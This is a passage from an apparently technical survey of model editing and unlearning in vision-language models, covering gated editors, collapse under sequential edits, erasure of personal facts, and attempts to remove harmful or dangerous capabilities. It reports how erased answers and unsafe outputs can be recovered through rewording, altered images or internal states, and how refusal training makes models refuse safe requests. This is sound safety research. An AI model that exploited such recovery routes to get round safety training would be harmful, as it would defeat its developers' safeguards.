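| Fine-tuning, visual part | 100.0 | 16.6 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 76.9 | 24.2 | 35.0 |
| IKE | 48.5 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| SERAC | 99.9 | 31.9 | 37.9 |
| MSCKE | 100.0 | 61.6 | 57.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| MSCKE with MEND | 100.0 | 68.4 | 72.0 |

An unedited model would score at least 50% on specificity, because its answers to the unaffected questions would all stay the same. The first four editors are therefore worse than no edit on this measure. Fine-tuning the visual part has perfect text locality, as does any purely visual edit.

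Zeng and colleagues propose MSCKE, a version of SERAC with a different classifier for deciding whether a question concerns a stored edit. SERAC's classifier reads only text, and it treated most questions about the edited picture as relevant. MSCKE's classifier uses CLIP to encode both the picture and the question. This classifier takes only 0.56 GB, but the second model, which answers the edited questions, takes another 4.2 GB on top of BLIP-2's 9.1 GB. MEND scores higher on specificity without any classifier, and adding one raises its score by 3 to 5 points.

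### DualEdit and its gate

*DualEdit* also checks whether to apply an edit to each input, but it uses the model's internal state for this check. In an experiment on LLaVA-1.5, noise in the text vectors and noise in the visual tokens had their largest effects at different layers, so DualEdit has two trained adapters, one for text vectors at layer 16 and one for visual tokens at layer 19. Each adapter changes its vectors or tokens by using attention to bring in information from the stored edit example.

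A gate switches both adapters on or off together. With $h_e$ for the vector at the last token of the edited example and $h_i$ for the same vector in the new input, the adapters act only if

$$\frac{h_e \cdot h_i}{\|h_e\|\,\|h_i\|} \geq \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0.8 for BLIP-2 and 0.6 for LLaVA. These are the results for BLIP-2 on MMEdit's visual questions:

| Version | Edit success (%) | Text locality (%) | Image locality (%) |
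| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both adapters, no gate | 98.3 | 90.5 | 72.0 |
| Both adapters, gate | 98.3 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Text adapter only, gate | 97.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Visual adapter only, gate | 95.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The gate accounts for the whole gain in locality, and using two adapters instead of one raises edit success only slightly. Using both helps more with image captions, where the text adapter alone reached 82.6%, the visual adapter alone 94.0%, and the two together 96.9%.

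Training takes about a day on two H100 GPUs, and the threshold has to suit the model. The method probably also has a drawback that these tests don't measure. Questions that build on an edit are worded differently from the edited question, so a high threshold may block the edit for them too. A lower threshold would apply the edit to more of them, but probably also to more unrelated questions about the same image.

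### Medical images

Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, tested edits in medicine, where closely related cases are common and mistakes matter. Their benchmark, M3Bench, has 16,276 questions about 1,398 images, mostly X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. A language model extracted attributes such as the finding, body part and type of scan so that the researchers could vary one at a time.

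Of the ten tests, one checks the edited answer itself, eight measure locality and generality across changes of image, question, type of scan and combination of findings, and one uses a later scan of the same patient. Locality is scored only on questions the model answered correctly before the edit, and generality only on those it answered incorrectly. The models generated all their answers freely.

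Zhu and colleagues tested four editors (MEND, GRACE, LoRA and BalancEdit) on four medical and two general VLMs. LoRA trains small matrices added to all the language model's MLP layers. BalancEdit stores a retrained copy of part of the last layer and uses it when an input falls within a certain radius of a stored edit. It sets the radius using a reworded question, which should trigger the edit, and a black image, which should not.

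After single edits with LoRA or BalancEdit, the medical models answered 95% to 100% of the edited questions correctly. When the same question was about an unrelated image, though, LoRA preserved only 40% to 65% of the previously correct answers and BalancEdit 59% to 66%. This looks like transient blindness again, this time in freely generated answers. For questions about a second finding in the same image, both methods preserved only 18% to 55%.

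MEND corrected 18% to 27% of the edited answers, compared with 92% on CulturalBind. The lower rate may be because its helper network had only one pass over the training edits.

The next table shows how Huatuo-7B, one of the medical models, changed as the number of successive edits grew. Text locality here refers to answers to different questions about the same image or disease.

| Edits | LoRA: success (%) | LoRA: text locality (%) | BalancEdit: success (%) | BalancEdit: text locality (%) | GRACE: success (%) | GRACE: text locality (%) |
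| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 100 | 76 | 73 | 77 |
| 50 | 86 | 68 | 76 | 67 | 67 | 74 |
| 100 | 68 | 46 | 69 | 60 | 62 | 65 |
| 200 | 57 | 7 | 67 | 55 | 54 | 57 |

In the other three medical models, LoRA still had 94% to 98% edit success after 200 edits, but text locality was only 3% to 11%, meaning that the models had lost most of their other correct answers to such questions. Text locality was higher in the two general models, at 28% and 39%.

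Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to crowded representations. Across 1.5 million random pairs of medical inputs, the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, so many other inputs lie close to any disease being edited. Medical training made the crowding worse in both model families they compared, which is consistent with the better results for general models. When they edited only brain and lung questions in Huatuo-7B, LoRA also shifted the representations of heart and abdomen questions, while BalancEdit shifted them very little.

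BalancEdit can fail in a different way, by applying an edit to similar images for which it is wrong. In one case, an edit corrected the model's diagnosis of a patient's first scan to consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). Three months later the lung was healthy, but the follow-up scan was similar enough to trigger the edit, and the model reported consolidation again.

### How successive edits interfere

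A series of weight edits can fail in two ways. The model may forget earlier edits, or the editor may stop being able to make new ones. To separate them, let $a_{t,j}$ be the success of edit $j$ when measured just after edit $t$. For a series of $T$ edits,

$$\text{failure to take in} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{j,j} \qquad \text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(a_{j,j} - a_{T,j}\right)$$

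A single score at the end of a series of edits counts both earlier edits that were later undone and new edits that never worked. On CulturalBind, the comparison of old and recent edits showed that fine-tuning mostly failed by undoing earlier edits. Gu and colleagues' editor seems to fail at making new ones, since its success fell to nearly zero after ten edits. It calculates updates with a MEND-style network trained on the original weights, and Gu and colleagues think this network stops working as the weights move away from those values.

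MultEdit's formula shows how forgetting comes about. Every later edit also shifts the output for an earlier key $k_j$. Writing $r_t$ for the gap that edit $t$ has to close, the total shift by the end of the series is

$$\sum_{t=j+1}^{T} r_t\,\frac{k_t \cdot k_j}{\lambda + \|k_t\|^2}$$

If all keys have length 1 and overlap by 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, each later edit moves the old output by 0.27 of a gap. If the gaps are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the shifts add up like a random walk, to about 2.7 gaps after 100 more edits, or about 7.3 gaps if the overlap is 0.8. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why crowded representations make long series of edits harder.

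The same drift affects unedited knowledge, and some ways of measuring locality hide it. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) compares the model after each edit with the model just before that edit. If every edit changed a random 1% of unrelated answers, this comparison would show 99% agreement at each step, but only about 13% of the answers would have stayed the same throughout 200 edits.

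In VLMs, some decline appears within the first ten edits. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) reports results on BLIP-2 for UniKE, an editor made for multimodal models. Between five and ten edits, its edit success fell from 90.3% to 86.5% and its image locality fell from 89.4% to 86.3%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, studied what long series of edits do to the matrix itself, using text models. They split a weight matrix into simple parts with the singular value decomposition:

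$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part adds $u_i$ to the output in proportion to its strength, the singular value $\sigma_i$, and to how much of the direction $v_i$ is in the input. In LLaMA-3, the few strongest parts, which make up 5% of the total strength, were enough to recover about 63% of the model's performance on general language tasks. Random changes of a fixed size also did much more harm when they affected the strongest directions than when they affected the weak ones.

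The researchers then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and general ability were stable at first, declined quickly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The strongest directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

This explains both forgetting and the loss of general ability, but the timing doesn't match exactly. The similarity of the strongest parts as a whole dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. The rotation may therefore be partly an effect of the damage.

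### Protecting the weights or adding a gate

Some remedies act at the edit site by changing how the editor calculates the new weights. ROME's covariance does this, as does the loss that Han and colleagues added to MEND. REVIVE, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, removes the part of each update that involves the $k$ strongest directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i>k}\sum_{j>k} \alpha_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$$

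Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the amount of the original update that maps input direction $v_j$ to output direction $u_i$. After 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3, MEMIT's success rate on one set of questions was 0.08% without REVIVE and 83.5% with it. Editors that used REVIVE preserved an average of 86% of the model's general ability, while the model edited with MEMIT alone had lost nearly all of it after 3,000 edits.

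This is better evidence for the spectral explanation than the rotation is, because it comes from an intervention. But REVIVE also limits the size of the changes. In GPT-J, MEMIT increased the norm of one matrix from 106 to about 20,900 over 10,000 edits. With REVIVE, the norm reached only 163. Comparing REVIVE with other updates of the same reduced size would show how much the protected directions matter. Zhang and colleagues did not test VLMs.

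Other remedies leave the original weights alone and add a gate or memory outside them. DualEdit, MSCKE, BalancEdit and LiveEdit work this way, as does VICE, by Wang and colleagues. Gu and colleagues found that LiveEdit's scores stayed almost constant over 100 edits. In tests with 1,000 edits to LLaVA-1.5, VICE scored higher than LiveEdit on image generality, by 12.7 points on MMEdit's questions and 14.0 points on VLKEB's. These editors avoid the build-up of changes in one matrix, but they depend on recognising the right inputs, and LiveEdit's De-VQA scores show that this recognition can fail badly.

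An editor that stores edits in a memory can also lose earlier ones. When a new edit falls within the radius of an old one, BalancEdit retrains the old edit's copy instead of making a new one. Zhu and colleagues varied the setting that controls the radius while storing 200 edits in Huatuo-7B. Edit success fell from 93% with the smallest radius, where BalancEdit made 131 copies, to 46.5% with the largest, where all 200 edits shared one copy. About half the pairs of edits that shared a copy had gradients pointing in partly opposite directions, so learning one edit tended to undo the other.

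The best radius also differed between models. A setting of 0.02 triggered an edit for 11% of unrelated images in LLaVA-Med and 72% in the medical Qwen model.

Zhu and colleagues also combined the two approaches in BELoRA, which uses BalancEdit's gate to switch on a separate set of LoRA matrices for each stored edit. The best version in Huatuo-7B changed the projector and the late language-model layers, and averaged 0.49 over the ten tests. After 200 edits, BalancEdit averaged 0.39 and LoRA 0.30. These averages are harmonic means, so a very low score on any one test pulls them down sharply. Editing the vision encoder as well did not consistently improve the scores, and the score on later scans of the same patient was still only 0.32.

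## Erasing a visual fact or concept so that it stays erased

Most edits so far replace an old answer with a new one. Someone who asks a company to delete their date of birth from a VLM has no new answer to offer. They want the old one permanently erased, so that no photograph or wording a user tries will retrieve it.

### Replacement, suppression and removal

A model can stop giving an answer for three different reasons:

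- Replacement: the model has learned to give another specific answer, such as a wrong date.
- Suppression: the model avoids the old answer, but the knowledge that produced it is still there.
- Removal: the model no longer holds the fact and behaves as if it had never learned it.

Unlearning aims at removal. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, define successful forgetting by comparison with a model trained from scratch without the data in question. With $\theta_{\text{retrain}}$ for that model's weights, the requirement for every image $i$ to be forgotten and every question $q$ is

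$$P(f(i, q; \theta')) \approx P(f(i, q; \theta_{\text{retrain}}))$$

The original question alone can't tell the three cases apart, but other tests can:

| Test | Replacement | Suppression | Removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original question | The new answer | Anything but the old answer | Whatever the retrained model answers |
| New wording or new photograph | The new answer or the old one | The old answer often returns | Whatever the retrained model answers |
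| Multiple choice, four options | The new answer, if it is listed | Possibly well below 25% correct | About 25% correct |
| Questions that build on the fact | Answers may still fit the old fact | Answers may still fit the old fact | No better than guessing |

A multiple-choice score far below chance is a sign of incomplete erasure, because a model that picks the right option in only 5% of cases must still contain the information needed to avoid it. Ordinary edits often leave the old association in place. In EC-Bench, LLaVA still linked most edited photographs to the old identity after edits to its language model.

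Retraining a large VLM for each deletion request takes far too much compute, so most studies instead measure how often the deleted answer can still be recovered.

### How often deleted answers came back

*Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnLOK-VQA, a benchmark for this kind of deletion. Each of its 500 items has an image, a question that requires outside knowledge, and the answer to delete. Each item also has three rewordings of the question and three altered images that leave the answer unchanged, and a proper deletion should cover all of them. Two neighbouring images and about four neighbouring questions per item have answers that should survive. Software generated these variants and people filtered them. Human judges accepted 66% to 79% of the variants, depending on the kind, before filtering and 91% to 100% after.

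The deletions were rank-one changes to MLP weights in layer 7 of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, similar to the changes ROME makes. Patil and colleagues picked the layer by trial, citing the finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor guide to where edits work. They compared six training objectives:

- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the answer.
- Empty response teaches the model a stock reply such as "I don't know".
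- Error injection teaches it a false answer.
- Max-entropy makes the model as uncertain as possible, in chosen intermediate layers as well as at the output.
- Head projection keeps the answer from ranking among the leading candidates, also in both places.
- Input rephrasing is fact erasure with reworded questions added to the training.

A recovery attempt succeeded if the deleted answer was among 20 candidates. The third column of the table gives the best result from three attempts that used the model's internal states. The last column gives the results of attempts that used only a combination of new wordings and altered images.

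| Objective | Drop in the answer's probability (%) | Recovered from internal states (%) | Recovered from answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty response | 96.5 | 93.0 | 78.9 |
| Error injection | 89.5 | 47.7 | 48.5 |
| Fact erasure | 95.6 | 30.0 | 45.5 |
| Input rephrasing | 97.4 | 19.5 | 32.2 |
| Max-entropy | 88.3 | 18.5 | 43.1 |
| Head projection | 99.9 | 13.3 | 15.7 |

The drop in the old answer's probability, the usual measure of a successful deletion, hardly predicts whether that answer can be recovered. Teaching the model to say "I don't know" cut the old answer's probability by 96.5% but left it recoverable in up to 93% of cases, so this method mostly suppresses the answer instead of erasing it. Error injection is an ordinary counterfactual edit, so its result suggests that replacing a fact leaves the old one recoverable about half the time.

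Head projection did best, though its low score on internal states is partly a result of training against much the same kind of reading. The last column is better evidence because it uses wordings and images that were not in the method's training, and recovery there still fell to about a third of the rate for fact erasure. The side effects were small, with losses of 3.2 points on random questions, 2.7 on neighbouring questions and 0.7 on neighbouring images. Max-entropy lost 12 points on neighbouring images.

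A model that never knew the answers would still score above zero, because twenty guesses will sometimes include the right one by luck. Without that model's score, we can't treat the 15.7% as the share of facts that survived.

Deletions also weakened after fine-tuning on unrelated data. Recovery of erased facts from internal states rose from 30.0% to 41.2%. Deleted information was harder to recover from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA than from the smaller one.

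When Patil and colleagues also applied head projection to the projector instead of the language model, recovery of the erased information from new wordings and images rose from 15.7% to 57.3%. They suggest that the information may be stored mostly in the language model. But fine-tuning the projector to add knowledge also generalized poorly to new images on CulturalBind. An edit that fits one photograph too closely would explain both results, wherever the fact is stored.

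### Unlearning with text, testing with images, and the reverse

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning with text alone also holds for images, and vice versa. The target was harmful answers rather than facts. They trained adapters in the language model to make harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, while penalizing changes to ordinary answers.

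The three models use language models from the same family but connect images to them differently. LLaVA-1.5 uses a simple projector. InstructBLIP's Q-Former compresses any image into 32 vectors. IDEFICS adds attention layers throughout the language model that attend to the image.

Unlearning seemed to transfer almost completely from text to images. In all three models, a safety classifier classified fewer than 0.5% of the answers to harmful image requests as unsafe. The table gives the results for transfer from images to text, and for a second, more varied set of 90 images.

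| Model | Text questions, original model: unsafe (%) | Text questions, after unlearning with images: unsafe (%) | … no refusal (%) | Varied images, after unlearning with text: unsafe (%) | … no refusal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.1 | 13.9 | 40.3 | 16.3 | 69.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 15.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 19.2 | 57.7 |
| IDEFICS | 31.9 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 64.4 |

Balaji and colleagues conclude that transfer is stronger from text to images than from images to text, and that it depends on how the model connects the two. The first conclusion holds for the standard images but not for the varied ones, which brought back unsafe answers in every model. They also used different training data and very different tests for the two directions. They measured transfer from images to text with only 72 text questions, so the unsafe rates of 13.9%, 9.7% and 2.8% represent 10, 7 and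 2 answers.

The true rates of unsafe answers probably lie between the two measures. Counting every answer without a refusal overstates the rate because it includes gibberish, which LLaVA often produced after unlearning. The classifier missed 74% of the answers from unlearned models that human judges called unsafe. According to the human labels, unlearning lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 36 percentage points.

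LLaVA is the clearest case of suppression rather than erasure. Unlearning with text cut the share of harmful image requests that succeeded from 86% to 1%, yet the model's internal representations of those images barely changed (their similarity was 0.95, where 1 means identical). The weight changes were concentrated in the last eight layers, near where the model produces words.

Training only the vision encoder, or only the part that links it to the language model, had no effect on answers to text questions. In LLaVA and InstructBLIP, no edit to those parts can affect these answers, so this result is weak evidence for Balaji and colleagues' conclusion that the harmful behaviour is in the language model. Neither image test required a model to recognise a pictured object, so the results may not apply to visual facts such as who a person is.

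### Suppressing attention values

Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, tried to erase some facts about a person and keep others. They used MLLMU-Bench, which has 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities, and first taught the models the invented profiles. The facts to erase included birthplace, occupation, date of birth, salary and medical details, while the facts to keep included height, education and hobbies.

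The vectors that attention mixes and passes between positions are called values. (These are not the MLP values that ROME rewrites.) SIEVE trains adapters on the weights that produce these vectors, in every layer of the language model, with no search for a location. For a fact to erase and a fact to keep, it minimises

$$-\mathrm{CE} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\|V_l\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{CE} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\|V_l - V_l^{\text{old}}\|^2$$

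where CE is the ordinary training loss, $V_l$ holds the attention values in layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The first expression pushes the old answer down and shrinks the values towards zero, and the second keeps both as they were.

SIEVE's goals of shrinking and preserving visual token values conflict wherever the inputs are the same. If the photograph comes before the question, its visual tokens have the same values whichever question follows, so both goals apply to the same values. Any selectivity has to come from the positions after the image.

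These are the multiple-choice scores before and after SIEVE. The altered versions have reworded questions and, where there is a photograph, a changed one.

| Model and input | Facts to erase (%) | Facts to erase, altered version (%) | Facts to keep (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5, photograph | 69.7 → 20.1 | 50.2 → 44.4 | 43.8 → 39.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, text only | 48.3 → 24.2 | 43.4 → 25.5 | 49.0 → 48.5 |
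| Qwen2-VL, photograph | 52.8 → 27.7 | 45.6 → 28.0 | 62.2 → 57.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, text only | 53.6 → 39.0 | 25.1 → 34.9 | 66.3 → 55.2 |

In LLaVA, the score fell by 50 points on the original photographs but by only 6 on the altered ones. The change of photographs probably explains the smaller drop, because forgetting carried over well to reworded questions without an image. So SIEVE mostly trained LLaVA not to answer questions about particular pictures. In Qwen2-VL, forgetting carried over much better on questions with photographs, but the score on reworded text-only questions rose, which is hard to explain.

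If the questions have four options, LLaVA's 20.1% is also slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, which is a sign of suppression. MLLMU-Bench allows a better test because its people are invented. Researchers could use a moderate amount of compute to train a copy of the model without the facts to be erased, then compare it with the model after erasure.

In one published example, the model after SIEVE answered "marine biologist" when asked the profession of a man who is an architect. In another, it gave a vague reply instead of "asthma" when asked which health condition a different man manages. The loss only makes the old answer less likely, so it does not stop the model from making up a new fact about a person.

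### Retraining the vision encoder

Jia and colleagues argue that training the language model teaches it to avoid a word, while the vision encoder still recognises the thing it names. Their method, HFRU, therefore trains only the vision encoder, which they chose because of this argument rather than by tracing. Using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, they tried to erase object categories, such as dogs, and the identities of people in photographs.

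HFRU works in two stages. In the first, the original model captions an image, the researchers swap the object's name for a random other one, such as "rabbit" for "dog", and the encoder trains on the false caption. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes five answers to each question, and each answer $y$ earns the reward

$$R(y) = -\lambda_1 \cdot (\text{number of target words in } y) + \lambda_2 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ names a broader category}\}$$

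Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The second term steers the model toward a true replacement answer, such as "animal" for a dog, instead of a false one, such as "rabbit".

The results for faces show what each stage adds. NPO, a common unlearning method, trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as bad examples. Forgetting is the share of answers that avoid the erased name, and the fourth column gives the share of other people the model still names correctly.

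| Version | Forgetting, open question (%) | Forgetting, yes/no question (%) | Other people named (%) | Answers unrelated to the image (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 22.3 | 1.3 | 80.6 | 3.7 |
| NPO | 98.7 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| First stage only | 99.7 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 86.7 |
| Second stage only | 99.7 | 50.3 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| Both stages | 99.7 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 1.3 |

NPO stopped the model from naming the person, but when the question supplied the name, the model still confirmed it almost every time. The model also stopped naming nearly everybody else. HFRU avoided both problems. It worked about as well for erasing object categories, including in sketches, a style not used in training, and the model's average score on four general benchmarks stayed at about 60%.

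The open-question score overstates how well HFRU erases concepts, because it counts the same words that the reward penalises. The yes/no results are stronger evidence that recognition changed. When Jia and colleagues trained the language model along with the encoder, forgetting on yes/no questions dropped sharply, which supports their choice to train only the encoder.

HFRU erases at most the link between an image and an entity. It leaves the language model unchanged, so the model can still produce in text all the information it had about the person. The answer that HFRU trains the model to give also only partly fits the definition of forgetting. A model that had never been trained on dogs might well label a dog as a wolf, which would match the retrained model but count as an invented object.

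### Sending each example through text or image

In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly targeted unsafe answers about images in VLGuard, a safety dataset. They rewrote each training example as text, with a caption in place of the picture, and compared the forms using 341 examples each. After training on text alone, LLaVA-1.5 refused or missed the point of 47.6% of unsafe requests, compared with 35.5% after training on images alone and 32.6% after training on image and text together. Training on text alone also made the model fail on slightly more of the safe requests.

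ModRoute trains on a mix of image and text examples. During training, it measures how strongly the loss depends on each picture's pixels and converts to text the examples where that dependence is strongest. It applies the update through low-rank adapters. ModRoute ranks examples but does not try to locate the components that hold the unwanted behaviour.

| Training examples for LLaVA-1.5 | Unsafe requests refused or missed (%) | Safe requests refused or missed (%) |
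| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 28.7 | 10.6 |
| All with images | 43.2 | 27.2 |
| Half converted at random | 49.0 | 17.9 |
| Half converted by ModRoute | 97.6 | 30.5 |
| All converted to text | 46.3 | 19.4 |

In five runs with half the examples converted, ModRoute clearly beat random conversion on a combined score. With three quarters converted, random conversion sometimes did just as well, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

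After erasure, the model also fails about three in ten safe requests, up from one in ten. The combined score reflects little of this increase because it gives forgetting a weight of 0.6 and refusals of safe requests only 0.2. It also treats a refusal and an off-topic answer alike, so it can't show which of them replaced the unsafe answer. Yao and colleagues leave identities and object categories to future work, and a caption would often omit the visual details that such targets depend on.

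### What the model says instead

In *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2025) compared how models answer after unlearning with five different methods. They made two versions of LLaVA-1.6 forget ten celebrities, then asked for information about the person in a photograph. One method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the old answer. Shown a picture of the singer Rihanna, a model trained this way repeated the word "known". After NPO, the answer was empty. A model trained on random answers named Donald Trump, and one trained to refuse replied that it was not the best source.

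All the methods got perfect privacy scores, so asking the model an open-ended question about the person can't distinguish replacement from suppression or removal. Refusal training also made the model refuse questions about celebrities it was supposed to remember.

To find a better substitute answer, Kim and colleagues examined how LLaVA describes people it does not recognise. Those descriptions averaged 2.7 colour words and almost no proper nouns, while descriptions of people it recognised averaged 0.7 colour words and 4 proper nouns. Their method, PUBG, lowers the probability of private details and trains the model to describe what is visible, such as hair and make-up. Judges rated PUBG's answers 3.4 to 4.0 for informativeness, compared with 1.0 to 1.6 for the other methods.

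Saying that it doesn't recognise the person is the most useful answer a model can give a user, and also the hardest to interpret. A model that has only learned to say it doesn't recognise Rihanna gives the same answer as one that can't recognise her. Telling them apart takes a yes/no question or a choice between names.

### Locating before erasing

Few of these methods search for the knowledge before they change the weights:

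| Method | What it changes | How the researchers chose the site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patil and colleagues | MLP weights in one layer | By trying layers |
| SIEVE | Attention values in every layer | No selection |
| HFRU | The vision encoder | By argument |
| ModRoute | Adapter weights | No selection; it ranks examples |
| CrossInf | 10% to 50% of the adapted blocks | By an influence score |
| MMUnlearner | Selected parameters | By relevance to the facts to erase |

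CrossInf is the remedy that Balaji and colleagues propose for poor transfer. A block is one adapted matrix in one layer. For each block $b$, they compare the gradients $h_j$ of the examples to be forgotten with the gradients $g_i$ of a few examples in the other modality, and train only the blocks with the highest scores:

$$S_b = \sum_{i,j}\left|\,g_i^\top C_b^{-1} h_j\right|$$

This score has the same form as ROME's overlap between keys, with gradients in place of keys, but it is much coarser because $g_i$ and $h_j$ each hold only two numbers, the sizes of the gradients for the adapter's two matrices. The score can show which blocks both kinds of example would change a lot, but not whether they would change them in the same way.

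With CrossInf, unsafe answers to text questions after unlearning with images fell from 10 to 1 of the 72 in LLaVA, from 7 to 0 in IDEFICS and from 2 to 0 in InstructBLIP. Accuracy on ordinary image questions stayed within a percentage point of its level under plain unlearning in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and rose from 11.5% to 31.7% in IDEFICS. On the varied images, the classifier found no unsafe answers. But the published refusal rates for those images use whichever share of blocks worked best for each model. With the share chosen for the transfer tests, InstructBLIP failed to refuse 63.5% of requests, compared with 57.7% without block selection.

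Goh and colleagues ran MMUnlearner in their own tests on LLaVA, where lower scores mean more complete erasure. On the original photographs, it scored 36.6%, compared with 20.1% for SIEVE. It did better than SIEVE on the altered photographs, scoring 37.5% to SIEVE's 44.4%, but took about three and a half times as long, largely because of the extra work before training. A simpler method with no selection scored 30.2% on the altered photographs, though it also destroyed more of the facts that were meant to be kept.

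Neither comparison shows that the choice of location caused the difference. Training fewer weights may by itself reduce side effects, and the main tests of CrossInf compare the selected blocks with all blocks. Training an equal number of randomly chosen blocks, as Wang and Veitch did with attention heads, would distinguish between the two explanations.

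## Could localized editing remove a dangerous capability?

Removing a dangerous capability is a much larger task than erasing one person's date of birth. People who worry about misuse want a model that can no longer help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, even if a user has a copy of the weights and can retrain it. Teaching the model to refuse doesn't achieve this, because the model still has the ability.

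### How a capability differs from a fact

In the editing literature, a fact has one subject, one relation and one answer, as in (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "capability" to mean behaviour that doesn't depend on memorised knowledge alone, such as mathematical reasoning or writing code. Such behaviour requires many parts of the network to work together.

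A dangerous capability usually needs both knowledge and skill. To give useful help with a biological weapon, a model would need to know a lot of microbiology and be able to read research papers, make plans and work out why something failed. Users can elicit the capability in many ways, such as by rephrasing a question, asking in another language or, in a VLM, showing a photograph instead of giving a name. Nearly all the knowledge and skill involved also has harmless uses; medical students, for example, need the same microbiology.

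Success is hard to define when the target is a dangerous capability. If an editor deletes 99 of 100 relevant facts, the model may reconstruct some of them from what is left, or the user may supply them. If the editor deletes all the microbiology, the model is no use to a doctor. Someone who edits a single fact can at least test the question whose answer was meant to change, but nobody can list every input that might bring out a capability.

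Researchers therefore mostly use a stand-in, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP measures something between a fact and a capability. A model that fails it probably lacks knowledge that a dangerous task would need, but passing doesn't mean the model can carry out the task.

### Why edit only a small part?

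The alternatives to a localized edit are expensive or blunt. A developer can filter hazardous text out of the training data and train again from scratch, or train the whole finished model to forget, which tends to damage other abilities. If the hazardous knowledge sits in a small part of the network, changing only that part should be cheap and should leave the rest alone. This argument needs four things to be true:

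1. A small part of the network does most of the work for the dangerous task.
2. Some method can find that part.
3. That part does little else, so harmless abilities survive the edit.
4. The rest of the network can't take over the work or quickly relearn it.

The evidence on all four comes from text-only models, so it isn't evidence about VLMs, although the language model inside a VLM is the same kind of network. Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly predicts where an edit to a single fact will succeed, which gives reason to doubt that locating the part of a network responsible for a capability helps to remove it.

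### Editing the facts one at a time

The simplest approach treats a capability as a list of facts and runs a fact editor on each one. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) tested this on a harmless subject, the lives and books of invented authors. The study used ROME, IKE and WISE to replace the answers to a tenth of the questions with the word "dummy", a wrong answer or an evasive one. It compared the results with a Llama-2-7B model trained only on the other nine tenths, which served as the reference for true forgetting.

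The edited model passes their forgetting test if its preference for right over wrong answers does not differ detectably from the reference model's (p > 0.05). Utility combines several scores on questions the edit should not affect.

| Editor and new answer | Forgetting test (p-value) | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| IKE, wrong answer | 0.249 | 0.473 |
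| WISE, "dummy" | below 0.001 | 0.610 |
| Gradient difference, an ordinary unlearning method | below 0.001 | 0.589 |

ROME passed the forgetting test, but the edited model lost three quarters of its utility. On questions about real authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.92 in the reference model to 0.13. When the new answers were wrong or evasive sentences, the edited model often produced no output. A model this damaged can pass a forgetting test simply because it has lost most of its other knowledge too.

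IKE did less damage, but anyone who holds the weights can leave out the prompt that contains its edits. WISE kept the model's utility because its edits did not take effect when the model wrote answers freely. MEMIT might have worked better than ROME with so many edits, but Hossain and Kagal did not test it. Removing knowledge of a hazardous field would also take far more edits than it took for these invented authors.

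### How concentrated are capabilities?

Bair and colleagues looked for the attention heads that a skill depends on. Testing every head in turn is slow, so they switched off many random sets of heads and measured the model's score each time. They then fitted

$$y = \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ holds the scores, $\Phi$ records which heads were off in each run, and $x$ is the effect of each head. The fit assumes that most entries of $x$ are zero and that effects roughly add up. This needs 100 to 200 runs, compared with 5,120 for a step-by-step search of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

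Some skills depended on very few heads. Switching off the top five for mathematics lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 41 percentage points and its score on general tests by only 1 point. Two of the five heads accounted for most of the drop. Heads found with GSM8K also mattered for a separate arithmetic test, so the result isn't specific to one dataset. Coding was less concentrated in this model, with a drop of 12 points.

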